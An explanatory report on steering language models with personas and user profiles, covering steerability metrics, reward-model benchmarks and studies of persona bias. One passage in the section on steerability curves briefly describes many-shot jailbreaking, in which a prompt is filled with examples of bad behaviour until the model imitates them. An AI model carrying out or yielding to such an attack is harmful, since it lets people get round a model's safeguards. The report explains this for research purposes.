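# Steering language models with personas and user profiles, and how these tests differ from tests of reward models

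## What does it mean to steer a model with a persona or a user profile?

A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. In most products, the prompt combines the message the user types with a system prompt, which the company or developer running the service puts before it. Users rarely see the system prompt. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users view system prompts, these instructions define a system's guidelines, "personality" and guardrails and take precedence over what the user types, and most platforms tell their models to conceal them.

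Steering a model here means adding something to the prompt that changes how the model answers. A single sentence can be enough. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the developer guide for its Claude models, recommends giving the model a role and offers this system prompt as an example: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." This changes the focus and tone of the reply without changing the user's question.

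Researchers mostly steer language models with a persona or a user profile. The two are easy to confuse because they can contain the same facts about the same person.

### Speaking as someone, answering for someone

A *persona* is a description of a person or character as whom the model is to speak. A *user profile* is information about the person for whom the model is to answer. Suppose the question is "Should my granddaughter take a well-paid job abroad?" A system prompt with a persona might read:

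> You are a retired farmer. You put family before career, and you talk plainly and briefly.

A system prompt with a user profile needs almost the same words:

> The user is a retired farmer. He puts family before career, and he likes short, plain answers.

With the persona in place, the model should reply in the first person, as the farmer, and probably advise the granddaughter to stay. With the user profile, the model keeps its own voice and writes to the farmer in a few plain sentences, with the family's side near the top. That reply might still include a reason to go that he had not thought of. A persona reply is good if such a man would say it, while a reply written for a user profile is good if he would want to receive it. These standards differ because people often want to read things they would never say.

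*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the research into role-playing, where the persona is the model's, and personalization, where it is the user's. It uses "persona" for both, so a paper with that word in its title may have tested either one.

A user profile can hold value preferences, which concern the moral, religious or political stance an answer takes, and style preferences, which concern how the answer is written (its length, difficulty, confidence or warmth). The farmer's profile has one value preference and two style preferences. A profile can also consist of past messages, from which the model must infer what the person likes. The chatbot prompt in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, has slots for a summary of earlier conversations and for survey answers. If either slot is filled, the model must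 tailor its replies to what it already knows about the user, except in the first message of each session, which must state the day's task neutrally.

### Default behaviour and steerability

A model's *default behaviour* is how it answers without a persona or a user profile. Companies choose some of this behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the document setting out how the company wants its models to behave, calls defaults "overridable starting points" and says users and developers can change tone, depth, format and even point of view. Hard safety rules stay fixed whatever the prompt contains. Only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, whereas a hint may be enough to change tone. A user profile consists mostly of hints, so under OpenAI's rules it should change the wording of an answer more readily than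 its facts, though the company concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

*Steerability* is how far a model's behaviour can be moved in a requested direction. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) note that many researchers use "steering" and "aligning" interchangeably, whereas steerability is a matter of degree, with some models taking on a given behaviour more readily than others. They also separate two reasons why a prompt may have little effect. The model's default behaviour may already be close to the requested one, or the model may have plenty of room to change but still not change much. A model that is agreeable by default can hardly become more agreeable, but this doesn't mean it is hard to steer. Measuring steerability fairly therefore requires measuring the default behaviour first.

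Prompting is one of several ways to steer a model. Developers can also fine-tune it, changing its internal weights by training it further on chosen examples, or intervene on its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it computes a reply. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes prompt-based steering, which adds text before the input, from activation-based steering, which modifies the model's intermediate computation. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning and activation steering are generally more effective, but they study prompting because ordinary users often lack access to a model's weights or the computing power to retrain it. The rest of this report covers only prompting.

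### Why a steerable model is worth having

Developers usually train chatbots using human ratings pooled across many people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the model to an "average" preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. They want systems that can represent many sets of values, and they distinguish three ways a model might do this. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

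- An *Overton pluralistic* model lays out the range of reasonable positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep things as they are.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model, over many runs, gives each position as often as people in some population do. If half of them favour broad expansion, so do half of its answers.
- A *steerably pluralistic* model takes a stated condition, say that access for people with limited mobility comes first, and answers in line with it.

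Steering a model with a persona or user profile is a form of steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues define this as giving the model a question *x* and an attribute *a*, which can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and getting a response that "faithfully reflects" *a*, meaning that it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. Wu and Bodhwani insist that a change in the output does not by itself prove that the steering worked, since a model can react strongly to a demographic label and still produce a stereotype. For example, if a farmer persona makes the model mention tractors in every reply but leaves the views it expresses on work and family unchanged, the steering has failed.

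A single steerable model could serve people with many different views. Sorensen and colleagues cite work showing that the views of many language models skew male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. A model that can't express other views is of little use to people who hold them. Steering would also help with writing assistance, simulating social systems and rehearsing an argument against an opponent.

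The same paper lists several difficulties with steering. Someone has to decide which attributes are acceptable targets, and hate speech presumably is not one. Steering toward a broad attribute also risks erasing differences within a group. "Answer as a Muslim," for example, could apply to well over a billion people who disagree with one another. There may be no single answer faithful to such a group, whereas a specific ethical theory may allow only one answer to a specific dilemma.

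Researchers also disagree about whether serving an individual user counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as steerable pluralism because the model moves towards one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring field because predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement across a population. The dispute matters little for building a test, since either way the test measures whether the output fits the stated condition. It matters more for what someone can conclude from a good score, because a model that fits its answers to a hundred test users may still serve some part of the public badly.

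### Generators and reward models

So far the model has been a *generator*, which writes answers. Language models can also be used as *reward models*, which score or rank existing candidate answers.

Reward models matter because they shape generators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the generator writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the generator's defaults reflect what the reward model scores highly. Developers also use reward models without any training in best-of-N sampling, where the generator writes N answers to the same question and the user gets the one with the highest score.

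There are two main ways to obtain a reward model. A *trained reward model* starts as a language model, and developers fine-tune it on preference data until it can score or rank answers. The data come as *preference pairs*: two answers to the same prompt, one of them labelled as preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard recipe. The model assigns each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a number *R(x, y)*, and the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

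$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible.

The formula also shows where the "average" preference comes from. Imagine that 60 of 100 annotators prefer a warm reply to a question and 40 prefer a cool one. The best-fitting probability for the warm reply is 0.6, which corresponds to a score about 0.4 points higher than the cool reply's. Because the score doesn't depend on who is asking, a correctly fitted reward model ranks the warm reply first for everyone, and best-of-N sampling between these two replies would give it even to the 40 who preferred the cool one.

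The other way is to use an *LLM judge*, a general large language model (LLM) prompted to pick the better answer or to rate a single answer. It needs no training on preference data, can write out its reasoning before it decides, and takes instructions in ordinary language, including instructions about the user. A trained reward model can also receive a user profile, as extra text before the question, but if its training pairs came without profiles, there is little reason to expect its score to respond correctly. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well reward models fit their choices to a user profile, uses "reward model" for both trained models and LLM judges. Below, the term also covers both unless the text names one kind.

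The simplest test of a reward model uses preference pairs again, this time pairs with labels the testers trust. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the labelled answer. Take three pairs with invented scores:

| Pair | Score of the labelled answer | Score of the other answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | No |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.6 | Yes |

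Two of the three pairs are correct, so pairwise accuracy is 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The narrow win in pair 3 counts as much as the wide one in pair 1, even though both answers in pair 3 have poor scores. If an LLM judge only names the better answer, the testers count its choices the same way.

### What general benchmarks take for granted

In a pairwise test, someone must judge which answer is better. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used benchmark for reward models, has chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. Much effort went into making the labels in its successors hard to dispute.

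For most pairs in *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had the same language model write both answers and made sure that one contained an error. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says "entanglement" instead. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong answer 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66. Unit tests determine which answer is correct for code, and reference solutions do so for mathematics. For safety, the correct answer refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones that only sound alarming.

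Liu and colleagues then rewrote every answer in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the hard condition, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. A leading reward model of the time scored 46.6% in this condition, worse than guessing. The benchmark treats length and formatting as distractions that a good reward model should ignore. That is surely right for factual questions, since somebody who likes long answers still doesn't want false ones. But it also means the benchmark never treats style as something a user might legitimately want.

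Malik and colleagues changed the format in RewardBench 2, where the reward model usually has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. They chose not to take labels from human or machine preferences, as some other benchmarks do, because such preferences are subjective. In the safety part, they were deliberately cautious wherever users might disagree about what a model should do. One part, called Ties, allows several right answers. If the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good, and a reward model loses credit for strongly favouring one of them. Even so, the right answers are the same for every user, and so are wrong ones such as "brown".

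RewardBench 2 comes closest to steering in its section on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The correct choice there does depend on the prompt, but the instruction alone determines it, whoever gives it, so the reward model doesn't need to work out what sort of person is asking.

Benchmarks such as RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 assume that one answer (or one set of answers) is better for everyone. That assumption is sensible for arithmetic and makes the labels trustworthy, but it leaves steerability untested. Suppose a reward model must choose between two answers to the farmer's question, one in favour of the granddaughter leaving and one against, for two users with opposite values. If it ignores the user profile, it picks the same answer both times, which is right for one user and wrong for the other. Over any number of such opposed cases, it scores exactly 50%.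 The same model could score 100% on RM-Bench or RewardBench 2.

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) excluded ordinary reward models from its direct comparison of steerable methods because their choices do not depend on the target. Including such a model could only show which way it leans. To test steerability, the label has to change with the user, so that the same answer is correct under one profile and incorrect under another.

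## How is the effect of a steering prompt measured?

A generator writes something new each time, so testers have no existing label to check its output against. To measure a steering prompt's effect, they have to score the output numerically, find out what the scores would have been without the prompt, and decide how much of the difference counts as success. Researchers at IBM do this by asking the model yes/no questions about itself. Researchers at the University of Michigan, Microsoft Research and Netflix have the model rewrite texts, then measure properties of the rewritten texts, including some that the prompt did not mention.

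### The steerability index

Miehling and colleagues at IBM built their test on a dataset of short first-person statements that Anthropic published in 2022. The dataset covers 133 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics, religion and unsafe behaviour, with 500 statements that express each trait and 500 that express its opposite. For agreeableness, "It is important to be kind" is a positive statement and "I am cold and aloof" is a negative one. Each statement has a confidence score between 0.5 and 1, which is a preference model's estimate of the probability that its label is correct.

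The team kept statements with a confidence of at least 0.85 and dropped any dimension with fewer than 300 of them in either direction. That left 70 dimensions, which they cut to 32 to reduce computation. For each direction, they used 100 statements for steering and a different 200 for questioning.

The system prompt used for steering opens with "You abide by the following principles:" and lists *k* statements, which the testers draw at random from one direction of one dimension. The number *k* is called the *steering budget*. With a budget of two, a prompt for conscientiousness might contain one statement about keeping things tidy and one about doing thorough work. A prompt against conscientiousness would contain two statements from the opposite direction. This is a minimal persona, since it gives the model a set of beliefs without describing who it is.

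The user's message then continues with the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" and a new statement on the same dimension. Some of these profiling questions use positive statements and others negative ones, which helps offset any habit of answering yes. The testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" and record the more likely word, without having the model write a reply. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards "yes" therefore counts the same as one that is nearly certain.

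A "yes" to a positive statement, or a "no" to a negative one, counts towards the trait. The other two combinations count against it. Statements with clearer labels weigh more: if the label's confidence is *c*, the answer adds 2(*c* − 0.5), which is nothing for a coin-flip label and 1 for a certain one. Here are four statements from the dataset with invented answers:

| Statement | Direction | Confidence | Answer | For the trait | Against the trait |
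|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is important to be kind" | Positive | 0.962 | Yes | 0.92 | |
| "I am cold and aloof" | Negative | 0.976 | No | 0.95 | |
| "I value harmony and sympathetic attitudes" | Positive | 0.956 | Yes | 0.91 | |
| "I'm adversarial and antagonistic" | Negative | 0.978 | Yes | | 0.96 |

The column totals, about 2.79 and 0.96, become the parameters α and β of a beta distribution. This is a curve over the possible values, from 0 to 1, of the model's probability of showing the trait, and it shows how plausible each value is given the answers so far. Its mean is α/(α + β), which is 0.74 here if both totals start from zero. The curve narrows as answers accumulate. Miehling and colleagues call it the model's *profile* on that dimension.

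They estimate one profile without steering statements, to measure the model's default behaviour, and further profiles with *k* statements in each direction. They also work out the two extreme profiles the model would have if all its answers went in the positive direction or all went in the negative direction.

To compare profiles, they use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two single numbers it is just the difference between them. On a given dimension, let *P* be the default profile, *U* and *D* the profiles after steering up and down with *k* statements, and *H* and *L* the high and low extremes. With *W* for the Wasserstein distance, the two *steerability indices* are

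$$\text{upward index} = \frac{W(P,H) - W(U,H)}{W(H,L)} \qquad\qquad \text{downward index} = \frac{W(P,L) - W(D,L)}{W(H,L)}$$

The top of each fraction is how much closer the prompt brought the model to the extreme it was supposed to approach. The bottom is the distance between the two extremes, which keeps the index between −1 and 1. Replacing each curve with a single probability, and putting the extremes at 0 and 1, makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

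| Request | Default | After steering | Distance to extreme before | Distance after | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the trait | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Less of the trait | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| More of the trait, but the prompt backfires | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

Under these formulas, the index is positive when steering succeeds in either direction and negative when the model moves the wrong way. The paper's table of averages nevertheless prints results for downward steering with a minus sign, presumably to show the direction of movement. A figure of −0.56 in the downward column therefore means that steering succeeded, with an index of 0.56.

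The index also has a ceiling that depends on the default. A model that starts at 0.70 can score at most 0.30 for upward steering, because only 0.30 of the scale remains above it. Miehling and colleagues call this remaining distance the *steering capacity*, but they do not divide by it, so the index measures movement from the default without adjusting for how much room the model had to move. Dividing by steering capacity would bring the scores of the two successful prompts in the table much closer together, at 50% for the upward prompt and 57% for the downward one.

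### Results for six models

Miehling and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Granite-7B and Granite-13B from IBM, and Phi-3-mini and Phi-3-medium from Microsoft. The B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All six models are small by current standards.

Many of the models' defaults were already near an extreme. Without steering, Llama-3-8B had a probability of 0.978 of answering agreeably, 0.986 of showing an interest in science and 0.990 of giving politically liberal answers. Both Phi-3 models had a probability of 0.990 of answering agreeably. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that openness to experience was so close to its maximum by default that prompts could add little.

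With one steering statement, Llama-3-8B had an average index of 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward. Its 32 published defaults average about 0.75, which leaves roughly 0.25 of room above and 0.75 below. The model therefore covered nearly nine tenths of the available distance upward and about three quarters of it downward. Miehling and colleagues attribute the limited steerability of current models to skewed defaults and an asymmetry between directions. For this model's averages, the skewed defaults are enough to explain why the downward figure is larger. Individual dimensions may still differ, since an average can hide a trait that steering fails to increase.

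Steering "up" or "down" means asking for more or less of the trait a dimension names, whether or not that trait is desirable. Steering psychopathy upward, for example, means asking for a more callous model. Llama-3-8B started at 0.27 on psychopathy and 0.29 on narcissism, so its scores on those dimensions had more room to rise than to fall.

The team repeated the measurement with larger budgets and plotted the index against *k*, calling the results *steerability curves*. Some curves levelled off early, so further statements added little. In other cases, notably with Phi-3-medium, more statements sometimes steered the model less. As a possible reason, Miehling and colleagues note that a long list of similar statements resembles many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model imitates them. They suggest, but did not test, that training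 a model to withstand this attack may also make it less responsive to a long list of harmless principles.

The curves show whether a model takes on a trait after a single hint and then stops changing, or needs many statements to get just as far. A single score would hide this difference, which matters to someone writing a system prompt because every added line takes up space and might interfere with other instructions.

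A small difference on a single dimension, such as an index of 0.05 on one trait, could easily be noise, because published defaults in the middle of the scale have a standard deviation of about 0.07.

### Doubts about yes/no answers

A model may describe itself as a steering prompt suggests without behaving that way. If its prompt contains a principle about being organised, it can infer that it should reject a statement about being haphazard, yet still write a disorganised report. Miehling and colleagues concede that yes/no answers may be a poor approximation of free-form behaviour. They used them because free-form text would need a judge to decide whether it fits the persona, and the judge's errors would be hard to separate from the model's.

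Other work suggests that questionnaires can indeed overstate the effect of a steering prompt. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, a low-intensity persona prompt without examples scored 100% on questions in which the model described itself, but only 62.9% when the model wrote open-ended text.

The default scores are another hint that the answers don't form a coherent outlook. Llama-3-8B scored 0.990 on being politically liberal and 0.584 on being politically conservative. It scored 0.795 on both utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by rules and duties. A thoughtful person can see merit in both theories, but the dimensions are separate lists of statements, and a high score on one does not imply a low score on its apparent opposite.

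Miehling and colleagues list further limits. The test depends on the quality and exact wording of Anthropic's statements. It uses one prompt and one question, whereas a conversation can run for many turns. It also does not check for caricature, where the model exaggerates a mild description. The most serious limit for anyone interested in side effects is that each statement is labelled for only one dimension. If testers steer towards agreeableness and ask only about agreeableness, they can't tell whether the same prompt changed the model's politics.

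They found one side effect by accident. Before deciding to compare probabilities, they tried asking models to answer in a fixed data format. Many models became markedly worse at following that format once the prompt contained steering statements. The index does not measure this unintended change in the models' ability to follow instructions.

### Requests and texts as points in a space

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a text-rewriting test designed around such unintended changes. The model receives a passage and a request such as "make it longer and more formal", and the testers measure several properties of the passage before and after the rewrite.

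Each property is one axis of what they call a *goal space*. They use four, and simple formulas calculate all of them, so no judge model has to interpret the text:

- *Reading difficulty* is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade needed to read a text. The formula is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.
- *Formality* is the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
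- *Lexical diversity* reflects how long a text runs before its words become repetitive.
- *Length* is the word count.

Chang and colleagues rescale each property, including reading difficulty and length, so that the middle 95% of their source texts fall between 0 and 1. A step of 0.1 is about one school grade in reading difficulty and about 143 words in length. EVALUESTEER also includes these two properties among the style preferences in its user profiles.

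A passage is now a point. Call the original passage *z*₀, the point the user wants *z*\* and the rewritten passage *ẑ*. If the user asks only for harder reading, *z*\* has a higher value for reading difficulty and the same values as *z*₀ for everything else. *Steering error* is the straight-line distance between what the user wanted and what the model wrote:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^{*} - \hat{z} \rVert$$

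This error can come from going the wrong distance or from drifting sideways. Chang and colleagues therefore split it into a part parallel to the requested move (∥) and a part at right angles to it (⊥):

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert (z^{*}-\hat{z})_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert z^{*}-z_0 \rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert (z^{*}-\hat{z})_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z}-z_0 \rVert}$$

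*Miscalibration* is how far the model overshot or undershot, as a share of the move the user requested. *Orthogonality*, which measures side effects, is the movement perpendicular to the requested direction, as a share of the model's whole move. For both, the best score is zero.

For example, a user has a passage with a reading difficulty of 0.3, around sixth grade, and a formality of 0.4. The user asks for a difficulty of 0.7, around tenth grade, with formality unchanged. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, which makes the total change √(0.3² + 0.3²), about 0.42, and orthogonality 0.3/0.42, or 0.71. The steering error is the distance between the requested and returned texts, √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32.

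Geometrically, orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the direction the user asked for and the direction in which the model moved the text. In the invented rewrite, that angle is 45 degrees.

"Side effect" is a slightly too narrow term for what orthogonality measures when a request has several parts. Suppose the user asks for equal increases in length and formality, and the model adds length but leaves formality alone. The model changed only what the user asked it to change, but the change is 45 degrees away from the requested direction, so orthogonality is again 0.71. A high score can therefore mean that the model altered properties it should have left alone, or that it changed the requested properties in the wrong proportions.

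### How far the rewrites went off course

The main test pairs each of 64 source passages, taken from news articles, Reddit posts, English novels and summaries of television episodes, with 32 requests, for a total of 2,048 tasks. Each request changes three of the four properties by 0.1 to 0.7. Chang and colleagues chose the targets evenly across the space of possible combinations because chat logs contain mostly common ones. For example, many people ask for a longer, more formal text but few ask for a shorter, more formal one, so a test built from logs would hardly reveal failures on the rarer request.

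The prompts describe the size of a change in ordinary words, using "slightly" for a change below 0.2 and "much" for one above 0.5. Because "slightly more formal" doesn't specify an exact target such as 0.15, the testers sort both the target and the result into ranges that match those words before they calculate the scores. They also discard the very rare rewrites that have nothing to do with the original.

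The tests covered 16 models from the GPT, o-series, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. Choosing targets at random would give a median steering error of 0.770. The median was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, so the models respond to the requests but often end up far from the target. Larger models were better at moving the right distance, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for its 70B version. Orthogonality hardly improved with size. The best median was 0.718, from Llama-3.3-70B, which corresponds to a direction about 46 degrees off the requested one.

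Because most of these requests had three parts, some of that 0.718 must come from wrong proportions. The clearest evidence of true side effects comes from requests that named reading difficulty but not formality. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal as well. The two properties often go together in real writing, but the formulas don't make this necessary. A writer can make a text more formal by replacing pronouns with nouns and still keep it easy to read with short sentences.

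Llama-3.3-70B steered less accurately when a request went against this habit. Its median steering error was 0.535 when the user wanted the two properties to move in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when the user wanted them to move in the same direction. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test showed the same weakness. Chang and colleagues also checked whether the models were only reproducing correlations in the source passages. After they accounted for the passage and the request, many correlations between properties changed sign, which suggests that the model adds its own. They call this result preliminary.

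The default prompt in these tests emphatically told the model to change nothing beyond what the user requested, but side effects remained. Chang and colleagues tried other prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed the ban on other changes and added concrete editing advice, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Perhaps the ban had led the model to make the requested changes too weakly. None of the prompts brought orthogonality close to zero.

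The team had Llama-3.1-8B write several rewrites of each passage and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, this small model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. The model could therefore produce good rewrites, but seldom on the first attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. This procedure is a generous form of best-of-N sampling, since it selects rewrites with the same formulas that later score them.

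Finally, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B with steering error as the penalty. They used an easier task with only reading difficulty and formality, where each request changed one of the two. These averages are not comparable with the medians above:

| Llama-3.1-8B on the two-property task | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
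| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| After training to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Orthogonality is only informative alongside miscalibration. The low orthogonality in the top row is misleading because the untrained model copied the source text unchanged in 135 of 1,024 cases, and an unchanged text has no side effects. After training, the model stopped copying and hit its targets far more often, but side effects stayed at about the same level. The model in the last row was optimised only to avoid side effects. It avoided them but missed the user's target by more than the whole requested distance.

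One of the trained model's rewrites also shows a weakness in the formulas. Asked to make a news story less formal, the model added slang and filler, and formality fell as requested. But the average sentence grew from 23 to 33 words, which raised the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 9.9 to 12.6. By the formula, this is a serious side effect, though a human reader might well find the slangy version no harder than the original. When Chang and colleagues had a Llama model compare originals with rewrites, its judgments matched the formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on reading difficulty and formality, and 67% on lexical diversity. The formulas are transparent and anyone can recalculate them, but some of the side effects they register may not bother a reader.

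### Blind spots of the two measures

The index can cover anything for which someone can write first-person statements, including moral and political views that no word count or grade formula can detect, such as putting family before career. The index also starts from the model's default behaviour, whereas the goal-space measure starts from the passage the user supplied. The index is therefore the measure to use for finding out whether a model leans liberal before any steering and how many statements it takes to change that.

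The index treats the extreme as the target. A model that moves from 0.50 to 0.99 scores better than one that moves to 0.70, even if the user asked for only a slightly more cautious adviser. The goal-space measure, by contrast, penalises both overshooting the requested change and falling short of it.

The goal-space measure can also detect sideways movement, but only along the axes its designers chose. Suppose the old farmer persona makes a model put family first, but also makes it more conservative on taxes and worse at arithmetic. An index for family values would be high but wouldn't reveal the other two changes, and neither would a goal space made of length, formality, diversity and reading difficulty. Chang and colleagues say that testers could add axes scored by a trained model, which could in principle measure values. Testers would then be relying on the kind of unreliable judge that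 Miehling and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Testers can directly measure the side effect on arithmetic and other skills. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) compares each model's accuracy on identical questions without a persona and with ten personas, each high or low on one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Its summary score averages the sizes of the changes, ignoring whether accuracy rose or fell, because gains under one persona could otherwise cancel out losses under another and make the model seem unaffected.

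Another approach pairs a persona score with a score for writing quality. *DIAL* (2026) uses both to test a method that strengthens a persona prompt by an adjustable amount. On Qwen2.5-7B, with the persona text placed before the user's message, raising the strength from 0.5 to 2 increased the average persona score from 82.5 to 89.8 out of 100. Someone who saw only that score would have chosen the stronger setting and missed the drop in coherence from 87.0 to 74.7.

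### Which models the numbers describe

No one appears to have repeated the steerability index or the goal-space test on models released in 2026. The index results cover six small models, none newer than mid-2024. The newest models in the rewriting results are GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, from spring 2025. Recent work on steering methods also often uses older models. *DIAL*, for example, ran its persona tests on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolkit for comparing steering methods and their unintended effects, but it demonstrates the toolkit on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and does not measure the index again.

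The figures may therefore be out of date for current models. Better instruction-following could well have reduced miscalibration, since larger and newer models in the rewriting test already had less of it. There is less reason to think it has reduced side effects, which barely changed between the weakest and strongest models that Chang and colleagues tested.

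## Which personas do models write for poorly?

A steering prompt can work well on average and still fail for particular kinds of people. To find out which ones, researchers need to know what those people think. They usually use the American Trends Panel, a series of polls in which the Pew Research Center asks thousands of Americans multiple-choice questions and records their age, religion, politics and other characteristics.

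### Survey answers for a named group

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 of these polls into OpinionsQA, a set of 1,498 questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. These probabilities formed a distribution of opinion for each model, which they could compare with a group's.

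For the comparison they numbered the answer options in order and used the Wasserstein distance *W*. If a question has *N* options, the alignment between a model's distribution *M* and a group's distribution *G* is

$$1 - \frac{W(M, G)}{N-1}$$

averaged over all questions. Suppose the four options run from "A great deal" to "Not at all" and everyone in the group chooses "A great deal". A model that is certain of "A fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that is certain of "Not at all" scores 0. Simply counting matches would rate the two models equally.

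Without steering, all nine models were further from the general US population than even the least typical of the 60 groups. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approving of Joe Biden, although real Democrats disagree with one another far more than that.

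The team then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They named the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as the answer to a biographical question, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question they kept the version that came closest to the group's real answers. This favours the models, because someone writing an ordinary prompt doesn't have those answers to help them choose.

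Even so, the gains were modest. All but one of the models moved somewhat towards the groups, but most groups gained about equally, so those that a model had represented badly before steering were still behind afterwards. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) likewise summarizes several similar studies as showing that persona prompts have some effect, but that the resulting answers often still don't represent the group.

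### Personas with an unlikely trait

OpinionsQA steers a model towards one trait at a time and has it answer multiple-choice questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) combines two traits and has models write text instead. Each persona pairs a demographic (politically liberal or conservative, Black or White, male or female) with a stance on an issue, such as wanting a much larger military.

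A persona is *incongruous* if one of its traits makes the other less likely in survey data. A liberal who wants a much larger military is incongruous, while a conservative who wants one is congruous. Incongruous people are common. In the Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

The stances came from OpinionsQA. The team treated the two ends of each question's answer scale as possible stances and looked for those on which the paired groups differed most. They dropped stances that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of respondents held. They also dropped any that fewer than 5% of a demographic held, so that no persona would be self-contradictory or extremely rare. Sixty stances remained, 20 each on politics, race and gender.

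The models had to write statements that the persona would agree with and other people would not. Each stance appeared in five prompts, one without a demographic and two for each of the two demographics, to vary which trait came first. Each model wrote 50 statements per prompt, or 250 per stance. Across 60 stances and seven models, the total was 105,000 statements.

GPT-4 then compared each statement with the requested stance and its opposite, and chose which of the two the statement was more likely to support. The *steerability score* is the percentage of statements GPT-4 assigned to the requested stance. Unlike the steerability index, this score doesn't adjust for the model's default behaviour, so a model also gets credit for stances it would have taken anyway. A model that picked sides at random would score about 50%.

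These are the averages over the seven models:

| Topic | Stance without a demographic | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap between the two kinds of persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 points |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 points |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 points |

The three gaps average 9.7 points. Adding a congruous demographic to a stance made almost no difference, so the gap comes from incongruous demographics making the results worse. In politics, the share of statements on the wrong side rose from 7.5% to 24.1%. The prompt stated the persona's opinion, so the models didn't have to guess it.

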